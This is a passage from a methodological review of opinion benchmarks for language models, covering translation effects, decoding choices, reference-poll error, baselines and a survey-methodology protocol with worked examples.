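The official and DeepL translations gave similar results. Thirteen differences between languages were robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few statements, and 12 of these kept their direction and stayed robust with the DeepL text. For the economic differences between Spanish and English, the correlation between the official and DeepL results was 0.94, partly because of GPT-3.5's large shifts. Without that model, it is about 0.79. The researchers also flagged ten statements for possible changes of meaning in the official Spanish translation. Leaving them out did not reverse any robust difference between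 Spanish and English.

Paraphrasing had a larger effect. It removed GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish and gave three other models a leftward shift of at least one point. Much of this may come from changes in the English answers. Paraphrasing the English text moved four models' economic positions 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which can make the Spanish answers look further left. Bad translation therefore can't explain all the differences between languages, but their size, and sometimes their direction, depends on the exact wording.

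In the best-known result, four or five of the ten pairs formed by five models changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. These reversals have simpler causes than a near-random reshuffling. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals involve Mistral Large, which was furthest right in English and furthest left in Spanish. On the social axis in Spanish, all four are between models that ended up within about 0.3 points of each other, so another run might order them differently.

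The Political Compass also has no human reference distribution. The study shows that a model's measured position can depend on the language, but it does not show whether the model's answers in French are closer to those of people in France.

### A study that found few differences

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding no significant overall difference between models' answers in English and those in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The study used 239 statements from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. It began with 15 models and kept the six that answered most consistently when the wording changed.

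They then trained two of the models on English party manifestos, making one version of each lean further left and another further right. The answers shifted in all five languages, by similar amounts in most cases. This is good evidence that what these models learn about politics in English carries over to other Western European languages, though it doesn't rule out smaller differences between languages before the training.

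Weeber and colleagues' results probably differ from those of Levy Yeyati and colleagues partly because Weeber and colleagues excluded models that change their answers when the wording changes. Such models may also change their answers when the language changes. But this can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-3.5 passed the filter and had the largest shifts in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study.

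Weeber and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over several wordings so that the effects of particular phrases could cancel out. Averaging would shrink a result like GPT-3.5's Spanish shift, which disappeared with a paraphrase. Because they reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" did not affect their results, though it did affect positions on the Political Compass. Such changes may be common. In a test with 38 political statements, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models took clearer positions in German and more neutral ones in English.

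Weeber and colleagues' statistical tests may also have missed some differences between languages. Their overall test used Mixtral-8x7B as the baseline and gave each of the other models its own terms for the effect of language. With the usual coding, the main language results describe Mixtral rather than the average model. They also tested each model separately, using a method meant for unrelated samples even though the statements were the same in every language. This method treats variation between statements as noise, which makes a consistent difference between languages harder to detect.

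Both studies involve machine translation. Weeber and colleagues use statements from *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), for which Ceron, Falk and colleagues produced the English versions with DeepL and had native speakers check a sample of 20. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation can reverse a statement's political stance.

### Newer models and official texts

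Swiss referendums avoid this problem because the government publishes its explanations in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave recent models these texts for 48 federal votes and asked for a yes or no on each. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick on only 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. How much answers vary by language therefore depends heavily on the model, which could explain part of the disagreement between the two earlier studies.

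However, a model could also vote the same way in every language because it has memorized the results, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual result of 98% of the referendums. Mistral Large answered "yes" to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. If those refusals counted as "no", the Romansh figure would fall to about 48%.

German- and French-speaking cantons often vote differently in the referendums, so the models' differences between the two languages can be compared with those between voters. The two sets of differences did not correlate significantly (correlation −0.23), but with 48 votes the study had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

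Didenko and colleagues found more stable rankings when they gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian. The models chose between two defensible actions, one of which expressed more secular or emancipative values. Their rankings in the two languages agreed more than chance would predict. But the order of the options was fixed, and the secular or emancipative action came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option in both languages would rank high in both, however the scenarios were translated.

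## Turning model answers into a distribution and a score

After the interviews, a survey organization has to sort free-text answers into categories, remove faulty records and weight the respondents. Researchers who run an opinion benchmark similarly have to turn a model's output into an opinion distribution and compare it with the reference distribution. The researchers' choices can change the score even when the model, the question and the public stay the same.

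### What counts as a respondent

A poll counts people. With a model, researchers have to decide what to count.

| Method | What the researcher records | What stands in for a respondent |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | The probability of each answer letter as the next token | A share of probability |
| Repeated sampling | One answer from each of many runs | A run |
| Greedy decoding | The answer reached by always taking the most probable token | The whole model, which answers once |
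| Answer after reasoning | The choice at the end of a written argument | A run, including its argument |
| Coded free text | The option that best fits a free answer | A run, as the coder reads it |
| Stated percentages | The model's estimate of how people would answer | Nobody, because the answer is a forecast |

Researchers can also give each run a persona, a short profile of one person. The distribution then comes partly or wholly from differences between the profiles.

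Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on "yes" and 30% on "no", and the public is split 50/50. First-token probabilities give 70/30, for an OpinionQA score of 0.80. Greedy decoding gives 100/0, for a score of 0.50. The result of sampling depends on the temperature, a setting $T$ that changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.7, a common choice, 70/30 becomes 77/23 and the score is 0.73. Many studies also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set total probability, such as 90%. If a model gives three options 60%, 33% and 7%, the first two add up to 93%, so the third never appears, however many samples the researcher takes.

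Researchers can't set the temperature of some recent models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, requested a temperature of 0.7 for 37 models, but Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts the setting, and their software left the GPT-5 models at the default.

### First letters and written answers

First-token probabilities describe a model's behaviour only if the model then gives the answer its first token suggests. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six chat models, using 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, recorded the most probable answer letter, and then let the model write its full answer. They coded the written answers with a classifier trained on examples they had labelled by hand. The classifier reproduced their labels for 99% of held-out answers,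 compared with 55% for simple text matching.

The first letter and the written answer differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. A chat model might begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and letter probabilities don't capture either. The smallest model refused to answer up to 51.4% of the time. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable share had other causes.

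The example in the prompt also affected which letter was most probable. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were more evenly spread.

In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. Part of this stability may come from refusals, since a refusal is the same in any order. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first-letter answers matched its written answers.

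These models are now old, and the result applies less to base models, which don't tend to open with "Sure". But the problem remains for reasoning models, which write a long argument before answering, so their first token is a poor predictor of their final answer.

### Which method comes closest to people

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten models with downloadable weights. The models used short profiles of individual Americans and Germans to predict how they had answered political questions, producing 32 million answers. The table shows how much four of the methods changed the results for population groups, compared with first-token probabilities. Negative numbers mean the results were closer to people's answers, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

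| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US panel, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of one option | +0.045 | −0.165* | −0.287* | +0.012* |
| Reasoning, then forced choice | +0.061* | −0.197* | −0.312* | −0.010* |
| Stated percentages | −0.028 | −0.219* | −0.296* | −0.016* |
| Coded free text | +0.072* | −0.174* | −0.306* | −0.001 |

The first three columns use total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The last column uses the Wasserstein distance, for which the baseline was only 0.070, so a gain of 0.016 is about 23% of the baseline.

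Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities. For group distributions, the evidence for this advice comes mainly from the German elections, where respondents had nine or ten options. On the panel questions, which come from one of the surveys in OpinionQA, a forced choice did slightly worse than first-token probabilities. *QSTN* reports an analysis of the same answers that uses total variation distance for the panel too. Compared with a forced choice, first-token probabilities were 0.049 closer to people's answers, and stated percentages were 0.168 closer.

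A stronger argument against token probabilities is that they are less robust to changes in how the answer options are presented. Ahnert and colleagues changed the labels and order of the options and measured how well a model's answers agreed across versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with a forced choice and 0.76 with coded free text.

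*QSTN* describes an evaluation of more than 40 million answers, but 32 million of them come from Ahnert and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The 10.8 million new answers come from ten models, which played participants in an American election survey and rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. Asking all the questions in one prompt, instead of each in a new session, reduced the average distance between Llama-3.3-70B's ratings and people's by about 8%, from 14.73 to 13.56 points. The improvement was largest for feelings towards gay and lesbian people, where the model's answers moved towards the neutral middle, as people's do. The smallest Gemma model did best with separate questions, so no presentation was best for every model.

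Letting models reason before they answer has no consistent effect. Ahnert and colleagues found that it sometimes improved and sometimes worsened the results of two Qwen 3 models. In the study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, more reasoning raised the overall score of three models and lowered that of three others.

These comparisons judge a method by how closely its results match people's answers. That is the right test for predicting a survey, which was the goal of Ahnert and colleagues. But it can't be used to choose a method for a benchmark that measures whose opinions a model shares, because if the model differs from the public, the method with the closest match may be the one that hides the difference.

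### Percentages that a model states

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well five models could match the opinions of particular groups. When the models stated percentages, the average total variation distance from the groups' answers was 0.226 to 0.291. For the first-token probabilities it tested, the distance was 0.455 to 0.550. Much of the difference came from how concentrated the first-token probabilities were. For GPT-4, adjusting the temperature cut the first-token distance from 0.550 to 0.273.

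In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told a model the odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities did not match the odds. It did much better when it stated the percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. A model can therefore describe a distribution that its token probabilities don't match.

*Speak vs. Know* found the same mismatch in three newer models asked to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. The option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. The stated percentages came closer to people's answers, with OpinionQA scores of 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the token probabilities. They scored higher because they better matched the spread of people's answers; the option given the highest percentage was not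 consistently more accurate.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the percentages in models' answers to represent the models' opinions. But an answer such as "40% of Germans would agree" is a claim about Germans. A political scientist could make the same estimate without sharing the average German's views, or even having an opinion on the question.

### Sampling, greedy decoding and the structure of opinions

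Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, varied the decoding and the prompt. He put 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, German and Czech. He then compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. One version of the prompt asked for only a number, and the other asked for a step-by-step justification first. Each model went through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent.

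His first measure puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between the model's answers and a country's mean answers. The table gives the results for the United States. Lower is better in every column. The last column measures structure, which is explained below.

| Model | Prompt | Squared distance, greedy | Squared distance, sampled | Self-correlation distance, sampled |
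|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.25 |

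The squared distance between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran it is 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral is about as far from Americans as some Western countries are from each other when its answers are sampled, but nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians when decoding is greedy.

Greedy decoding gave the larger distance in all eight rows. One reason is that the most likely answer can be far from the average. Suppose a model answering on a five-point scale has a 40% chance of choosing 1, a 30% chance of choosing 3 and a 30% chance of choosing 5. Its average is 2.8, close to a public average of 3, but greedy decoding always gives 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance from the public average is 0.0025 for the model's average and 0.25 for the greedy answer. In a long conversation, an unusual early answer may also influence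 later ones.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. When Llama 3 answered only with numbers, sampling reduced its squared distance but raised its KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Libovický found that the squared distance needed about 100 samples to stabilize and the KL divergence several hundred, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

Both measures treat every question separately, but people's opinions come in bundles. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. To capture this, Libovický calculates the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across conversations for a model. The self-correlation distance compares the two resulting tables:

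$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{model}} - r_{ij}^{\text{people}}\right)^2}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between questions $i$ and $j$. (The published values appear to be rescaled, since the plain sum over 143 questions would be much larger.)

Suppose half of the public says "yes" to each of two questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between the answers. About 65% of people then give the same answer to both. A model that says "yes" to both in half of its conversations and "no" to both in the other half matches the public on each question, but the correlation between its answers is 1.

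Mistral's best result came with reasoning, which nearly halved its squared distance from Americans, from 0.041 to 0.022, but raised its self-correlation distance from 1.17 to 1.62. Self-correlation distances between countries were only 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated with one another, with an overall strength of 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people. This may be because each conversation contained the model's earlier arguments, so it could keep later answers consistent with them.

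A close match on single questions doesn't always come with poor structure. Libovický reports a correlation of −0.39 between the squared distance and the self-correlation distance over all countries and languages, but in the eight rows above it is about +0.33. The self-correlation distance depends on treating each conversation as a respondent. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA ask each question separately, so a model's answer on abortion can't be paired with its answer on guns, and neither benchmark can detect errors in how answers correlate across questions.

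### Errors in the reference distribution

The human poll results also have sampling error. In the smallest OpinionQA survey, with 2,524 respondents, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, before accounting for survey weights. For a group that makes up 1% of the sample, or about 25 people, the margin is about 20 points.

Random error lowers the score of a model that matches a group perfectly, because the score counts errors in either direction as distance. If a group is truly split 50/50 on a question, a sample of 25 people will be about 8 points off on average, so a perfect model would score about 0.92. A model that is equally close to two groups can therefore appear to represent the one with fewer respondents worse. Sampling from the model has the same effect. Even if the 50/50 split were known exactly, a perfect model would score about 0.88 on average with 10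 samples and 0.96 with 100. Random error matters much less when the real gap is large, because it then shrinks the measured gap about as often as it widens it.

GlobalOpinionQA's lack of survey weights is another source of error. Suppose graduates are 60% of a sample but 35% of the population, and 70% of graduates and 40% of other people agree with a statement. The plain count gives 58% agreement, and the weighted figure is 50.5%. A model that matched the population would lose 0.075 from its score when compared with the plain count. *Mind the Gap* and OpinionQA both use weights, but weighting reduces precision. In this example, 1,000 weighted respondents give about as much precision as 790 unweighted ones.

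The age of the polls is harder to correct. All of OpinionQA's polls are now more than five years old. A question from May 2017 asks how enthusiastic people are about driverless vehicles, and one from September 2019 asks whether "current economic conditions" are helping or hurting white people. If agreement with a statement rose from 40% in 2017 to 55% in 2026, a model that matched today's public would score 0.85, while one that reproduced the 2017 result would score 1.

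Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that opinions keep changing, and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) notes that researchers may have to repeat evaluations with new survey waves. Old polls may also be in a model's training data, which is partly why Ahnert and colleagues added the 2025 German election to their study.

### Floors and ceilings

A score of 0.80 means little unless the reader also knows the floor, which is the score a model with no information would get, and the ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect model could get given the errors in the data.

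The simplest baseline is a uniform answer, which gives every option the same probability. With the 40/30/20/10 public from the earlier examples, it scores 0.83, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, even though it correctly identifies that answer. In the study by Meister and colleagues, uniform answers had an average distance of 0.363 from the groups' opinions, smaller than that of any unadjusted first-token result.

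A uniform floor also helps expose misleading country rankings, which can arise because evenly divided groups tend to score highest. In *Speak vs. Know*, Mongolia was the second-best match among the 66 countries and regions for the stated percentages of OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform, so a uniform distribution would also have matched them well.

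Simple statistical models provide a more demanding baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a questionnaire on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed in 2020. They gave each of 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had it answer all 68 questions as each person. Their overall score combines how closely the answer shares match, the correlations between questions, the consistency of a scale and two kinds of relationship that psychologists study with such data.

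| Source of the answers | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.886 |
| A separate 20% of the human sample | 0.825 |
| Statistical model based on the other 163 people | 0.824 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 |
| Random draws from the human answers to each question | 0.444 |

The statistical model is a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the answer shares and the correlations between questions without processing any language. It has an advantage because it uses 163 people's answers, while the language models were given only profiles. Still, the best language model did no better than this standard formula applied to a small survey, though it ranks ahead if the score gives more weight to the psychological relationships.

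The random draws score 0.997 out of 1 on answer shares, compared with 0.90 for the highest-scoring language model and 0.71 for MiniMax M3. OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA would score the draws as almost perfect, even though their answers to one question have no real connection to their answers to the next.

The two human ceilings are not directly comparable. The 0.825 comes from only 53 people, so random error lowers it. The 0.886 compares the 100 people's answers with those of all 263, a group that includes the 100, and this overlap raises it. Nobody answered the questionnaire twice, so neither figure measures how consistently a person answers.

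Splitting a sample is the appropriate ceiling for a benchmark that compares distributions. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used random halves of its respondents to estimate how reliable each society's average answers were. Even a model that knew the true averages would have a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey's, because about a fifth of the variation between societies was sampling noise. With a floor and a ceiling, a score can be rescaled:

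$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.98, a model that scores 0.86 is only a fifth of the way from floor to ceiling.

For models that imitate individuals, the better ceiling on accuracy is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that people did so 82% of the time on average over 68 questions, while a language model predicted their answers correctly 76% of the time. The model was therefore 6 points below this ceiling, compared with 24 points below a ceiling of 100%. A retest can also set the ceiling too low, because some people really change their minds. For this reason, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats its retests,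 taken after ten days and after two years, as a lower bound on the reliability of people's answers.

The share of people who repeat their answer in a retest doesn't limit how closely a model can match the public's distribution, because individual changes can cancel out. If 9% of people switch from "yes" to "no" and another 9% switch from "no" to "yes", only 82% repeat their answer, but the distribution doesn't change.

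## What survey methodologists would require

Total survey error is the difference between a poll's estimate and the true value in the population. It combines the errors made at every stage, from drawing the sample to coding the answers. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* separates errors of representation (who answers) from errors of measurement (what their answers reveal). Either kind can produce bias, which is systematic error that would remain if the pollster repeated the survey many times, or variance, which is the spread in results across those repetitions.

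A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If a method is 3 points too high on average and its estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points, its typical error is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points. An unbiased method with a standard deviation of 5 points has a typical error of 5 points.

Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call the total survey error framework the central organizing structure of survey methodology. They concede that most surveys never estimate the separate errors, because doing so is burdensome, and they see the framework's lasting value in planning a survey, when researchers weigh errors against costs. In 2026, Sen and colleagues adapted the framework to surveys simulated by language models and called their version TS2E (total simulated survey error). Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, summarize TS2E as a way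 of tracing errors to the stages of a simulation's design. In the TS2E case study, on vote choice in the 2024 American election, adding attitudes such as party identification to the personas had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance.

Smith, in *Total Survey Error*, draws the sources of error as a tree, with wording, response scale and context on one branch and setting and coding on others. The artifacts in opinion benchmarks fit into a similar scheme:

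| Source of error | In the poll | In the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the question | Wording, agree/disagree statements, options and their order, earlier questions, translation | The same features, plus the instruction and the answer letters |
| Setting | An interviewer, or a form on a screen | Signs of a test, or a role such as "assistant" |
| Processing | Coding, treatment of "don't know" | Rescaled probabilities, decoding, coding of free text |
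| Representation | Sampling, nonresponse, weights, the poll's age | The choice of runs or personas as "respondents" |

Total survey error usually means the difference between a measured value and the true value. Smith notes that researchers also apply the framework to comparisons. An alignment score compares an estimate from a model with one from a poll, so errors matter where they differ between the two.

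### Reproducing the poll or asking again

A researcher can make the errors in the poll and in the model's results comparable in two ways. A reproduction design gives the model the original questionnaire as exactly as possible, including its flaws. A remeasurement design replaces a flawed question with a better one and asks both people and the model the new question.

The two designs support different claims. A good score in a reproduction design means that the model's answers to this questionnaire resemble this population's, which is what someone who wants to predict or simulate a survey needs to know. It doesn't establish that the model shares the public's opinions, because a model can also match people by sharing their tendency to agree with survey statements. A remeasurement design comes closer to supporting a claim about opinions because it reduces the known artifacts in both the model's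 and the public's answers, but the researcher must give up the pollster's large existing sample and pay for a new one.

Correcting survey artifacts only on the model's side does not make the comparison valid. If a researcher balances the statements for the model but keeps the old poll as the reference, the score compares a corrected measure with an uncorrected one. Averaging the model's answers over several option orders avoids this mismatch if the pollster also randomized the order of the options.

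In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) separate three kinds of validity for artificial respondents: predicting each person's answer, matching the distribution of answers, and preserving relationships such as differences between age groups. When four models used real respondents' profiles to answer a European survey on attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error per person, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. They refuse to combine the three kinds of validity into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. OpinionQA's formula measures only the distribution, so a high score doesn't support claims about individuals or relationships.

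### A protocol for an opinion benchmark

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, asks researchers to check validity (whether the output fits the intended task), performance, sensitivity to small changes, and reliability across repeated runs of the same procedure. It treats validity as a precondition, because without it a good result may reflect success at some other task. The guidance covers AI tools in survey work and sets no universal thresholds, so it needs some adaptation for opinion benchmarks.

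The researcher first obtains the full wording that respondents saw or heard, the questions that came before the ones being used, the interviewers' instructions and the survey weights. If the pollster used several forms, the researcher also needs a record of who received which one, and calculates a separate reference distribution for each form.

Next, the model should get the same options in the same orders as the respondents did, without any answer that interviewers accepted only when someone volunteered it. Option letters need separate treatment because people filling in an online form usually don't see any. Didenko and colleagues describe the main remedy as cyclic permutation, in which the researcher rotates the options so that each appears once under each letter. For four options, this takes 4 prompts instead of the 24 needed to cover every order. On an ordered scale, rotation would produce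 lists that no respondent saw, such as "fair, poor, excellent, good", so the researcher should keep the order and rotate the letters.

The model then answers split-ballot versions of the question, including every form the pollster used and any other wording that a published experiment has tested on people. If the model's answers change by 12 points between two forms and people's answers change by 2, a close match on one form is partly luck.

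In a remeasurement design, the researcher also corrects the question. They either pair an agree/disagree statement with an opposite statement or replace it with an item-specific question, then give the corrected version to both people and the model.

Refusals, skipped questions and "don't know" answers need their own comparison. For the opinion itself, the researcher can report bounds. If a share $r$ gives no usable answer and a share $s$ of the others supports a policy, support among everyone lies between

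$$(1-r)\,s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)\,s + r$$

The lower bound counts all missing answers as opposition, and the upper bound counts them all as support. In a poll of people, this avoids guessing what those who didn't answer think. The bounds are more debatable for a model, since its refusal may not conceal any opinion.

When the comparison covers several languages, the model should be given the text that interviewers used, or a new team translation if people will answer the question again. An invariance test requires several questions about each attitude.

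Because a prompt differs from a questionnaire, a small sample of people should answer the exact text that the model receives, including the instruction and the letters that label the answers. If their answers differ from the original poll's, the cause could be the format or a change in opinion since the poll. Giving a random subset of them the original format instead would separate the two. Rothschild and colleagues also recommend collecting new human data because a model's training data may include old survey results.

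Researchers who simulate surveys use such samples in another way. They take the model's estimate for the whole population and add the average difference between actual and predicted answers in the small sample. If the model predicts 70% support overall and 71% among the 100 people in the sample, but only 58% of those people express support, the model was 13 points too high in the sample and the corrected overall estimate is 57%. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that as few as 100 responses, about 1% of a full survey, can reduce the bias to within 5%.

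The correction has to use the survey's design. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a test that treated a 2017 American health survey as the whole population and drew repeated 10% samples from it. The predictions came from a statistical model trained on earlier years. The largest standardized bias was about 0.049 for the predictions alone, rose to 0.104 after a correction that ignored the survey weights, and fell to 0.006 after one that accounted for the survey's design.

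An opinion benchmark can use this method to improve its estimate of the public's views, but it must not use it to correct the answers of the model it is scoring, because subtracting the measured gap would make every model look like the public.

The researcher should put all the decisions in a written plan before collecting any answers from the model or the new sample. The plan should cover the questions, versions, scoring measure, treatment of refusals, and how large a gap would matter. The choice of scoring measure alone could let a researcher favor a convenient result, because Libovický found only a weak correlation between the squared distance and the KL divergence.

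### Intervals that include different versions

Running one prompt a thousand times can produce a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) found that using too many simulated responses makes confidence intervals so narrow that they often miss the human value. Intervals also have to reflect how much the result varies across reasonable versions of the prompt.

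Suppose a researcher uses $V$ versions and runs each of them $R$ times. If the versions' underlying averages have a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$, and single runs vary around them with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{VR}$$

With $\sigma_v$ at 4 points and $\sigma_r$ at 45 points, running one version 400 times gives a standard error of 4.6 points, while running ten versions 40 times each gives 2.6. More runs of the single version could never bring the error below 4 points. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

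The largest source of variation depends on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance in three models' judgments of 141 AI safety test items. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between them on particular items for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would therefore help most in that case. The shares may be very different for opinion questions, so a benchmark builder needs to measure them on a pilot set.

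*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) is a good example of reporting. Of 9,000 scheduled model answers, 8,911 were valid, 70 were malformed, 12 failed for technical reasons, 5 left a question unanswered and 2 had impossible values. All rates use 9,000 as the denominator, so failed answers are still counted. The study also reports results separately for each prompt framing. For France, one model's simulated age gap was +0.50 with one framing and −0.82 with another, and an average would have hidden this reversal.

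### One invented question

Suppose a pollster asked 2,000 people online whether they agreed that "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half saw "agree" first, and 59% of them agreed. The other half saw "disagree" first, and 57% of them agreed, for a pooled figure of 58%. A benchmark gives a model only the agree-first order, and 74% of its answers agree. Comparing 74% with the pooled 58% gives a naive score of 0.84 under OpinionQA's formula.

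The model's figure falls to 62% in the second order, so its average is 68% and its score in the reproduction design is 0.90. Changing the order shifts the model's answers by 12 points and people's answers by 2.

For the remeasurement design, the researcher surveys 1,000 new people. Half judge the original statement and half judge the opposite one, that the city should let drivers in free of charge. The order of the options is random in both halves. In the first half, 58% agree with the original statement. In the second, 52% agree with the opposite statement and 48% do not. Support for the charge is the average of 58% and 48%, or 53%. The model, averaged over both orders, agrees with the original statement 68% of the time and with the opposite one 22%, so its support is the average of 68% and 78%, or 73%.

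| Comparison | Public | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: model sees one order | 58% | 74% | 0.84 |
| Reproduction: model sees both orders | 58% | 68% | 0.90 |
| Balanced statements for the model only | 58% | 73% | 0.85 |
| Remeasurement: balanced statements for both | 53% | 73% | 0.80 |

People lean 5 points towards agreeing with either statement, and the model leans 5 points towards disagreeing. On the original statement, these opposite errors reduce the measured difference in support from 20 points to 10.

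The 0.80 is still only a point estimate. In the new survey, 4% of people skip the question, and the model declines to answer in 5% of its runs. The formula for bounds gives a range of 50.9% to 54.9% for public support and 69.4% to 74.4% for the model's, so the score is between 0.77 and 0.86.

Random error widens the range. The human figure has a standard error of 1.6 points. The researcher also tried ten versions of the instruction before the question, and the model's averages across them have a standard deviation of 4 points, which gives a standard error of 1.3. The two standard errors combine to a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the final range is 0.73 to 0.89. The naive 0.84 falls inside it, but reporting only that number would hide that the gap could be anywhere from 11 to 27 points.

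Ten instructions, two orders and two statements make 40 prompts. These require 40 queries if the model's interface returns probabilities, or 2,000 if the researcher has to sample 50 answers to each prompt. For comparison, Rupprecht and colleagues collected 167,000 simulated interviews from nine models on 62 questions, or about 300 for each model on each question.

Surveying people costs more. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. Each question needs 1,000 human answers, but one person can answer many questions. At 40 questions per person, redoing all 1,498 OpinionQA questions would take about 37,000 interviews, plus 3 million sampled answers from each model. A random selection of 80 questions would be more realistic, requiring 2,000 interviews and 160,000 answers from each model.

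### Correcting for question quality

Survey researchers can sometimes correct the statistics instead of fixing the question. To do this, they need an estimate of the question's quality, which they can get from a multitrait-multimethod experiment like the one Saris and colleagues ran on questions about doctors and work. Running an experiment for every question would be expensive, so researchers can use the Survey Quality Predictor, an online program that draws on past experiments to predict a question's quality from features such as its topic, wording, number of options and language.

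The correction applies to correlations. If two questions have different formats and qualities $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, then

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{Q_1 Q_2}}$$

Suppose people's answers on immigration and climate policy correlate at 0.28, and the questions' qualities are 0.64 and 0.49. The researcher divides 0.28 by the square root of the qualities' product, which is 0.56, and gets a corrected correlation of 0.5. If the questions share a format, the researcher first has to subtract the part of the correlation that comes from the format.

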